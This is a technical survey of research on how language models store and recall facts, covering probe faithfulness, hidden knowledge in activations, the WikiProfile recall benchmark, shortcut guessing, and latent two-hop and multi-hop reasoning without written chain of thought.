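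Valer and colleagues used a *random baseline*, for which they trained the same probe after shuffling the activations among the sentences. The shuffled probe can still learn which answers are common, but it can't connect an answer to a particular sentence. They also measured how close the model's own answers were to constant, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 2 scored 0.91 on the question about subjective sentences, and on that question the real probe did no better than the shuffled one. With so little variation in the answers, the test could hardly show whether the probe had read anything from the activations.

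The number of possible answers also affects comparisons between relations. OLMo's map scored 53% on whether a first name is male or female, which has two possible answers, and 32% on the next form of a Pokémon, which has 44. The lower score is therefore more impressive. Rohweder and colleagues found that relations in which many subjects share an answer tend to have higher faithfulness than the lens predicts. With few possible answers, a map can often be right without using much information about the individual subject.

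The map for mothers has a faithfulness score of 14%, meaning that it gives the model's answer 14% of the time. This is far above chance, since a guess among 962 names would almost never be right, so the map does capture some relevant information. It is still a poor map, because that information is usually not enough to give the model's answer.

### Non-linear, obscure or badly measured?

Hernandez and colleagues inferred that processing was non-linear because their linear methods failed. That inference is sound only if the methods reliably find linear structure when it exists, and later work casts doubt on this. Valer and colleagues trained a probe on thousands of sentences and recovered Llama 3.1's answers about language and tense almost perfectly, while the derivative method failed on both and was sensitive to the choice of β. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two methods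 needed different prompts, and recognising a tense is very different from naming a chief executive.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to testing these relations. It uses linear probes, trained on many more examples per relation, to predict the answer's first token directly from the subject's activation. On Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for a constant answer. The paper presents this as evidence for linear structure that the derivative method had missed. But its tests leave out parents, even though the researchers had collected their names, and cover company founders instead of chief executives. This method is still untested on the relations that had the worst maps in 2023.

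The number of possible answers doesn't fully explain the failures either. In the 2023 results, opposites of adjectives have 95 different answers and a faithfulness of 69%, while Pokémon have 44 answers and a faithfulness of only 15%. Having a different answer for every subject isn't enough to cause failure, since the probe works on capitals, which also differ for every subject.

Low salience explains more of the pattern, and it may result from facts appearing rarely in the training data. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the success of edits made with a relation's map and how often its subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. Those stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. For the later OLMo-3-7B, though, Rohweder and colleagues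 found that this count had a correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness and predicted it less well than the lens did.

Salience accounts for only part of the failure on parents and chief executives. Based on the lens scores, faithfulness should have been about 46% for fathers, 37% for mothers and 31% for chief executives, but it was between 5% and 8%. These relations have obscure answers and hundreds of possible names, and that combination may be why the map fails. Rohweder and colleagues also say that their evidence is correlational. They have not shown that making an answer more salient would make the map more faithful.

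Faulty data does not explain the low scores on parents well, because shared first tokens raise those scores, but it is a good explanation for the respectable score on universities. The 2023 result on chief executives remains the clearest case of a probe failing on facts that the model knows, though the reason is still unknown. A probe trained on many known facts and scored on complete names could show whether the model represents the information linearly. GPT-J would supply only about 90 chief executives for this test. LLaMA-13B, which Hernandez and colleagues also tested, got the first token right for about 155 chief executives and 614 mothers, so it would be easier to start with mothers.

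## Facts a model stores but does not say

GPT-J named chief executives whom a linear map could not recover from its activations. Conversely, a probe can pick out a right answer that the model never writes. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens, using a definition of knowledge that applies to both a model's outputs and its activations.

The definition starts with a list of possible answers to one question, some right and some wrong. A scoring method gives each answer a number. Knowledge, or *K*, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer gets the higher number:

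*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Random scores would give a *K* of about 0.5, and a *K* of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. A scoring method is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it uses activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external method.

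### Eight pairs for one bus

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored two right answers and four wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
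|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

When each answer is scored by the model's probability of writing it, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so *K* is 3/8. For the next column, the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. "Volvo Buses" then scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure, while "Volvo" scores higher than two. Only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs.

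*K* measures only how answers are ranked. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8%, so it would have rejected both if used as a yes-or-no test. Ranking answers higher when they share a word with the question would also have scored 8/8, without any information about buses.

### Right answers missing from 1,000 attempts

The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question normally has only one. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, then added the listed answer if it was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. Another language model judged which answers were right. Exact matching would have found only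 about 20% of the right answers about spouses.

The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's activations after a question and a candidate answer. It gave a higher average *K* than all three external methods for every relation in every model. The average relative gap was 40%, so an external *K* of 0.5 would correspond to an internal *K* of 0.7. The gap averaged 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

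On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never written it. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%. The model would score zero on these facts in an ordinary relation test, no matter how many attempts it was allowed.

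The probe was still often wrong. Choosing the sampled answer it scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. When the candidates always included the listed answer, accuracy reached 32.0%, so the probe ranked a wrong answer first on about two-thirds of the questions.

### Whose knowledge does the probe measure?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it could pick up facts from them that the model lacks, or learn what a plausible answer looks like. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the first problem by removing test questions from the training set. For marriages, they also removed training questions that revealed a test answer when reversed. They used one probe for all four relations, and it worked almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, so it probably did not memorise the test answers.

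The training pairs came from questions the model had answered correctly. Each pair combined the model's right answer with a wrong one it had produced at a high sampling temperature. The right answer was the one the model was most likely to write, so a probe that had only learned to favour likely answers would have ranked answers the model never wrote near the bottom. Recognising hard questions would not have helped the probe either, because *K* compares answers to the same question.

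Plausibility is harder to rule out. The listed answer was always a real person or company, but some of the wrong names may have belonged to nobody, so a probe could score well by favouring familiar names. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) demonstrates a way to check for this. A probe was used to classify whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it reached an AUC of 0.962 (the probability that a randomly chosen right case scores above a randomly chosen wrong one). Without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusions alone. Removing the questions from the 2025 test would show how much of its results are due to the names alone.

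Villuri and colleagues also argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their questions, but the correct answer to half of them was "no", so its accuracy was 50%. A probe reached an AUC of 0.964, while the gap between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score gap.

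A badly placed cut-off doesn't explain the 2025 gap, though. Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidates by the probability that the model would judge each one correct, and raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues tested logic and positions on a grid instead of stored facts. A more serious problem with the 2025 comparison is that the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external methods on none, which may explain some of the gap. Training an external method on the same questions would make the comparison fairer.

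Another control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used this control with probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On factual questions, another model's activations worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models tested. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so one model's likely success was a good guide to another's. On the remaining questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, which is evidence that some of the information is specific to the model. These probes used activations from the question alone, however, so the results don't show how well another model's activations would rank Gemma's candidate answers.

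A model that seems to store a fact may store only an association. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can produce a false answer in much the same way as it recalls a true one. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, which can lead a model to say he was born there. In Llama 3 8B, existing methods for detecting false answers had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answer had little connection with the subject, but 0.48 to 0.69 when the connection was strong. A probe that ranks a person's spouse first might therefore be picking the name most closely associated with that person rather than detecting the marriage. Including siblings, colleagues and former partners among the wrong answers would test this.

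The 2025 study also used only one wording per question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes for truth perform worse when superficial features of the text change. The 9% figure is good evidence that activations can favour a right answer that the model doesn't write, but weaker evidence that the model has stored the fact in a form that works in other contexts.

#### A looser test that finds more

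Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for right answers among a model's most likely next tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 17.2% when they counted only the top token and 57.9% when they counted the top five. But they accepted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Washington" would match "Wellington". The higher score therefore includes an unknown number of accidental matches.

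Their other finding is more useful for diagnosing a failed relation. The prompt let models answer "unsure", and when the researchers blocked that response, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on questions about well-known subjects rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Some of the new answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model could clearly produce more correct answers than it gave under the original prompt.

### Any context, every question

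Probes need access to activations, which companies rarely give for their best models. Calderon and colleagues avoided the need for activations by testing behaviour alone. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers, usually eight, are right.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks based on the source passage: continuing the passage from just before the answer, or answering a question that replaces the unfinished sentence. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four questions asked without the passage, two wordings that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject.

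One fact is about the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with bassist Bobby Paterson. The counts below are invented to show how the rules work.

| Task | Expected answer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Bobby Paterson | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Passage followed by a question | Bobby Paterson | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Who was the bassist? (source's wording) | Bobby Paterson | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
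| Who was the bassist? (everyday wording) | Bobby Paterson | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Which band? (source's wording) | Love and Money | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Which band? (everyday wording) | Love and Money | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

The fourth row has seven answers because one was too vague to grade. The model passes one passage task, so the fact is encoded. It fails both questions about the band, since 0.50 is not more than half. It therefore does not recall the fact without help.

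The researcher then repeats the four questions with *thinking*, meaning the model writes intermediate text before it answers. If the model now passes all four, the fact's profile is "recall with thinking". If it still fails any, the profile is "recall failure". If it had passed all four at the start, the profile would have been "direct recall".

If the model had failed both passage tasks, the profile would have been "encoding failure", unless it passed all four questions with thinking. In that case, the profile would have been "inference without encoding", because the model might have worked out the answer from other facts.

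### What 13 models encoded and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3, then at the frontier, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They report that, without thinking, these models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts despite having encoded them, though their detailed results give 26% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5. With thinking, the models still could not recall 11% to 12%.

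These rates are higher than an ordinary relation test would give, because a fact counts as a failure if the model misses even one question in either direction. GPT-5 passed both questions about the object for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but it also passed the reversed questions for only about 65%. In the Love and Money example, the model would have passed if it had been asked only to name the bassist.

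Obscure facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those it encoded. For the least-viewed fifth, it encoded 94.5% and directly recalled 63.3% of those. A low score on little-known people is therefore poor evidence that a frontier model never learned about them, but it is better evidence that a small model didn't. Gemma 3 1B failed to encode 85% of the facts, while Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23%.

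Wording mattered less than in older studies. The researchers found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and everyday versions. For models like these, rewording a clear question is unlikely to fix failures across a whole relation.

#### Does finishing the passage prove storage?

A passage gives the model clues as well as a familiar context. For example, a passage about a Manchester band might lead a model to name a Manchester club even if it hasn't stored where the band first played. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing answers that the passage did not contain and that seemed hard to guess. They also turned thinking off for the passage tasks, but this doesn't rule out inference, because a model can combine facts while computing a single token.

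Gemma 3 1B passed at least one passage task for only 14% of the facts, which suggests that most passages don't reveal the answer. But a larger model has more facts to combine and may guess better. One could measure this with similar passages about events after the model's training data ends. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often the clues are enough to guess the answer.

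The passage tasks can also miss a stored fact. A model failed both tasks but passed all four questions without thinking in fewer than 0.5% of cases, so the tasks rarely miss facts that the model can recall easily. This check can't detect a stored fact that neither the passage tasks nor the questions elicit.

### Thinking as a recovery test

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking. For Gemini 3 Pro, such facts made up 25.8% of all facts, and thinking recovered 58% of them. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded.

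One would expect this difference if thinking helps a model find stored facts. Inference could also produce some of it, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out. Calderon and colleagues consider recall the simpler explanation, since none of their questions requires several steps.

Another possible explanation is that thinking just produces more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right. That would make a right answer more likely to appear at least once in eight attempts, but not in nearly all eight. The models trained to think also became more consistent. Gemma 3, which had no such training and was only told to reason first, gave at least one right answer more often but became less consistent. A recovery test should therefore require most attempts to succeed.

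Reading the intermediate text also helps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning let models recall single-step facts that were otherwise practically unreachable, but that facts invented during the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely. A failed recovery test also doesn't prove that a fact is missing. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and reports that such models do not by default reason in the way that best recalls facts.

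### Recognising an answer

WikiProfile also tests recognition, with four options per question. This is easier than recall, sometimes because a model can eliminate options without knowing the answer. For example, one question is which bassist joined three former members of Friends Again in the band Love and Money, and the options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. A model that knows Grant and Kerr were two of those former members can rule them out and guess between the other two, with a 50% chance of being right. A correct answer is stronger evidence that the model stores the fact when each wrong option fits all the other details in the question.

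A model's failure to recognise an answer does not prove that it lacks the information. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes consistently identified the right option more often than the models chose it, though those probes are subject to the same doubts about training and plausibility as the one in *Inside-Out*.

### Right answers without recall

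A model can also pass a test on a fact it never stored. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. The model may have stored her birthplace, or it may answer "Sweden" because her name sounds Swedish.

They examined 1,209 facts from CounterFact that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study where models store knowledge. They judged that the model probably relied on such shortcuts for 510 of these (42%). For 365, the subject had so few Wikipedia page views that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

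Their check for name cues asks the model in which country or city a name is common. If the answer to the original question is among the ten most likely tokens, they flag the fact. They also replace the subject with a word such as "She" to see whether the template alone suggests the answer, and look for words that the subject and answer share. A flag does not prove that the model lacks the fact, because Lindgren's name suggests Sweden even to a model that has stored her birthplace. The figure of 510 is therefore an estimate of how many successes are in doubt.

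To identify unstable guesses, Saynova and colleagues asked the same question in several ways and treated an answer as confident if it was among the top three predictions for at least five wordings. Agreement across wordings doesn't show that a model has stored a fact, however, because shortcuts can also produce stable answers. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as the country of citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" consistently enough to pass, although the name had no Wikipedia page views and the question had no correct answer. WikiProfile's reversed questions guard against this better, since a model can hardly guess an unfamiliar person's name from "Ukraine".

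Guessing on one relation can make another look like a special weakness. Suppose a model has stored 30% of the facts for both "citizen of" and "mother of". If it can guess half of the missing citizenships from people's names but none of the missing mothers, it will score 65% on "citizen of" and 30% on "mother of". The gap would come entirely from guessing. Asking the citizenship questions about invented people with similar names would expose the guesses.

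### Choosing a verdict

These verdicts assume that the code and the scorer have already passed their own checks.

| What the tests found | Verdict on the fact |
|---|---|
| The model completes the source passage but fails plain questions, even with thinking | Not recalled |
| It completes the passage and answers plain questions only with thinking | Not recalled directly |
| It fails both passage tasks and the questions with thinking, and can't pick the answer from well-matched options, but succeeds on similar facts | Probably not stored |
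| It fails plain questions, and nobody has tried the source passage | Storage not tested |
| A probe ranks the answer first, but nobody has tested the probe without the question | Storage not tested |
| It gives the right answer, but would give the same answer for an invented person with a similar name | Recall not tested |

The conclusion that a model does not store a fact needs the most evidence, because every test of storage can miss a fact that is stored. Success on similar facts matters because a model that fails every passage task may be failing because of the format.

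Each verdict applies to a single fact, so the result for a relation is a count of verdicts. Suppose that, of 100 "mother of" facts, a model recalls 30 directly, fails to recall 45 that it has encoded, and probably hasn't stored 15. The other 10 have no suitable passage. Most of the known failures are failures of recall, and a researcher who reported that the model lacks knowledge of people's mothers would have evidence for only 15 of the 100 facts.

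## Two-step questions: how a reported failure was narrowed

A model can recall two facts directly and still fail on a question that combines them. For example, answering "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Thriller'?" takes two steps, first identifying the singer as Michael Jackson and then his mother as Katherine Jackson. Michael Jackson is the *middle entity*, which the question doesn't name. Researchers usually call this a two-hop question and the middle entity a bridge entity.

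A model that writes out its reasoning (its *chain of thought*) before answering can start with "The singer is Michael Jackson". With his name in the text, only a one-step question remains. A model that must answer at once has to find both facts in a single pass through its layers. The layers run in a fixed order, so it must identify Jackson before it reaches the layers that can supply his mother's name.

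Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, reported that models failed completely at two-step questions when they had learned the two facts separately. That result still stands, but the researchers have since rewritten the paper and now draw a much narrower conclusion from it.

### A test with invented people

Real facts make a poor test because a model may have already read the combined answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of two people and a city. In one set, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned four models on these facts, meaning they trained the models further on a small new collection of texts.

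To teach the models the task, the training data for 450 sets included the two single facts and the combined question ("In which city was X's spouse born?"), answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243 sets, it included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. With 30 wordings of every question, the training data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

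Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Llama 3 8B, for example, answered every one-step question correctly but none of the two-step questions.

A model could score zero even if the right city were always its second choice. The researchers therefore also measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. They compared the loss on the right cities with the loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. In Llama and Qwen, the only two models where they could measure this, the two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so neither model favoured Russ's spouse's birthplace over some other person's.

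#### What the controls ruled out

The one-step questions and the written reasoning served as positive controls. They used the same facts and answers, so the models' success on them showed that the models had stored the facts and that the scorer could recognise the cities.

Another possible cause was that the model stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, so it could not use them in sequence. But if facts were stored in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy would be around 50% instead of zero. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy did not improve.

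They then gave Llama an extra training target that rewarded it for representing the middle entity at layer 10. It learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones. Removing the combined questions from the training data made no difference.

Llama did answer some combined questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and also when both were in the prompt. When the facts shared a document, answering may not have taken two steps, because a model that reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" can learn a direct link between Russ and Showing.

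The first version of the paper also tested nine leading models on real facts. Without written reasoning, they scored zero in more than half of the question categories. The paper concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning" ("latent" means without writing anything down) and suggested that this might be a fundamental limitation.

### One invented fact and one real one

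The latest version, from November 2025, is retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and adds an experiment. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked a question that combined this fact with one the model had learned in its original training, such as who created her favourite language. They used 17 collections of about 20 invented facts each, and this time the training data included no combined questions.

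Llama correctly answered over 99% of the questions about the invented facts, about 65% of those about the real ones, and about 20% of the combined questions. It was unlikely to answer a combined question without knowing the real fact, so the highest score to expect was about 65%, and it reached nearly a third of that. Its loss was also well below the loss on shuffled answers when the answers were right, and favouring common answers could not by itself produce that gap.

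| | First version (2024) | Latest version (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | Chance | Chance |
| Two invented facts in one document or prompt | Above chance | Above chance |
| Invented first fact, real second fact | Not tested | About 20% |
| Conclusion | No general ability to combine facts without writing | "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" |

Balesni and colleagues say that shortcuts cannot explain this success. That is true for favourite programming languages, which nobody could guess from a name, but less certain for Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth, Finland, because Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. The paper also concludes that models can combine two facts as long as one of them is real, but in this experiment the invented fact always came first.

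The researchers now warn against two opposite errors. A *spurious success* occurs when a model has memorised the combined answer or can guess it. A *spurious failure* occurs when an artificial experiment hides a model's ability, for instance because fine-tuning on invented facts differs from the way models normally learn. In their first version, the researchers had guarded carefully against spurious successes, which is partly why they got a spurious failure. The invented facts that ruled out memorisation also made the task unlike anything the models had learned before.

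#### Why two invented facts fail together

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the difficulty arises because the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output from "Russ is married to Hay", but learns to use "Hay" as an input from "Hay was born in Showing". To answer the combined question without writing out the middle step, it would have to use the output form of "Hay" as an input, and the two forms may be different vectors. Writing the name down converts the output form into the input form.

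*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found evidence for this idea in real facts. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 1,302 books and other works whose authors the model could name. After "[work] was written by", a late activation ranked the author's name among the ten most likely tokens 78% of the time. In "The person who wrote [work] died in", at the point where the model should have identified the author, the name ranked that high at most 0.1% of the time in any layer examined. Replacing the activation at that point with the one the model computes when reading the author's name raised accuracy on the combined questions from 27% to 39%.

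Most answers were still wrong after the replacement, so the mismatch is only part of the explanation. The mismatch also seems to affect each fact separately. In the paper, rewriting 120 stored facts of one relation in a form the model can read barely changed its accuracy on the relation's other facts (54% before and 56% after).

The idea does not fully explain why Llama succeeded with Scala. Llama had learned to produce "Scala" after Hassan-Virtanen's name, just as it had learned to produce "Hay" after Russ's. Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the use of several wordings did not account for the difference, and they leave it unexplained. Their choice of names may have played a part. They wanted single-token names, so they gave people and cities names such as Hay, View, Just and Showing, which already have other meanings. Before the experiment,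 Llama had been trained on many texts about Scala as a programming language, but probably on few about people called Hay.

### Real facts and the shortcuts they allow

Before the experiments with invented facts, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) had looked for both steps inside LLaMA-2 as it processed prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The study used 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

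For the first step, they compared this prompt with one about a different song and checked which made an activation favour the name "Stevie", as in Stevie Wonder, more strongly. In the smallest model, the prompt with the right song favoured it more 71% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance. For the second step, they pushed the activation further towards "Stevie" and checked whether the output became more like the model's output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so at most 64% of the time. The first-step figure rose to 78% in the largest model, but the second-step figure did not improve with size.

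The results behind these averages varied widely by type. In the largest model, there was strong evidence of both steps for 12 of the 52 types and almost none for some others. The study measured internal signs of reasoning, so its results don't show how often the model would answer correctly.

Measuring success on real facts requires removing the shortcuts. For example, a prompt might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, but a model could also say "United States" because Johansson is American.

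Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such cases. They removed a question if:

- its subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents;
- another model could guess the middle country from the subject's name, as with the University of Washington;
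- the model under test also gave the right answer when the prompt said only "the person" instead of the name;
- the model wrote the middle entity before its answer.

They then scored each model only on questions for which it could give both single facts correctly. A version of the test without these precautions gave scores about three times as high. In an earlier collection of two-step questions about celebrities, 85% of the subjects appeared together with their answers in one large body of training text.

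On SOCRATES, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. Telling a model to reason step by step "only internally" did not help, so the benefit seems to come from writing down the middle entity. In 96% of the cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed despite written reasoning, it had named the wrong middle entity.

### Countries and years

GPT-4o's 7.6% is an average over very different results. The table shows scores on questions answered without written reasoning, for the two kinds of middle entity that have enough questions to compare.

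| Middle entity | Example | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The national anthem of the country where a university is based | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

About 96% of the questions go through a year because the filters removed most of the others. A person's name often appears in the same document as facts about their country, but seldom with the literature laureate of their birth year. If questions that go through a year and questions that go through a country had counted equally, GPT-4o would have scored about 45% and looked fairly good at two-step questions.

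The high score for countries does not seem to come from leftover shortcuts. Yang and colleagues searched the web for each remaining country question and removed those whose subject and answer appeared together on any page. On average, this lowered the scores by only 3% of their value.

One likely cause is that models identify the middle country more reliably than the middle year. The researchers took activations from Mistral 7B at the end of phrases such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted them into an unrelated prompt and had the model continue the text. The continuation named the middle entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, even though the model could recall both single facts in every case. This fits Rohweder and colleagues' finding that only some answers are already prominent in a subject's activation. For a person's name, a country may be much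 more prominent than a year of birth.

The cause of the gap between country and year questions is less clear. Yang and colleagues speculate that training text combines facts about countries more often, but they have not tested this. Some of the gap could also come from the second step, which leads to anthems and country codes in the country questions but to prizewinners and host cities in the year questions. A fairer comparison would use two kinds of middle entity that lead to the same kind of answer.

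### Where the limit lies in 2026

Newer models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions that link facts seldom found together. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43 and then that George de Hevesy won in 1943. A three-step question asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

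Greenblatt also tried adding *filler*, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more tokens at which to compute before it replies.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

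GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions correctly. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. The questions were sound, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it wrote out its reasoning.

The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, rejected any response that contained reasoning, and estimated a slightly under 10% chance that the results were seriously inflated. The near-chance scores on four-step questions are reassuring, since hidden reasoning should have raised those too.

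These results also suggest that years are no longer such an obstacle. Six of the ten two-step examples that Greenblatt lists go through a year. If that share is typical, a model that still got only 6% of those questions right would score at most 44% overall, even if it answered all the others correctly, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. Its task was perhaps easier than the one in SOCRATES, though, because the question gives the "1900" and the model has to recall only the number to add.

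*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models in October with reasoning switched off. It used chains of real facts and counted a chain only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. The filters were looser than in SOCRATES. They excluded chains whose distant members had a direct link in the database Wikidata, but did not check whether a subject and its answer appeared together in ordinary text, so the models may have answered some questions through shortcuts.

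The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains. They correctly answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step questions. Kimi answered 81% correctly with four steps, but only 29% with six. So with facts of this kind, models can follow several links without writing out the steps, and most of the difficulty at two or three steps comes from retrieving the facts from memory along the way.

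The best results in these tests for recall from memory are correct answers to a majority of two-step questions and about a third of three-step ones, with little success at four steps. That limit will probably keep rising. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which covers 43 varied benchmarks, reports that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Think Fast* (2026), the paper on the same research, found that the best models could reliably follow five or six steps in a lookup task.

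### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Models fail at two-step questions" can mean that models fail with one training set-up, that they fail on one class of middle entities, or that transformers, the type of network behind all these models, cannot do the task.

There is strong evidence that this training set-up fails. Four models failed to combine two invented facts learned from separate documents, and neither version of the paper reports a way around this. However, the result covers only one pair of relations, spouse and city of birth, and only models from 2024.

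Ordinary training can also fall short if there is too little of it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each test prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them. Guessing would score 33.3%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Detkov and colleagues' three models, by contrast, made no errors on two-step chains of Wikidata facts stated in the prompt. On a more abstract task, where the prompt listed the links in a random network, they correctly named a point exactly two links from a given one only 9% to 40% of the time.

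The models that Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 failed on two-step questions whose middle entity was a year. This finding applies to those models and questions, and Greenblatt's results make it doubtful for the best models of 2026. A researcher who reports such a failure should give a separate score for each kind of middle entity.

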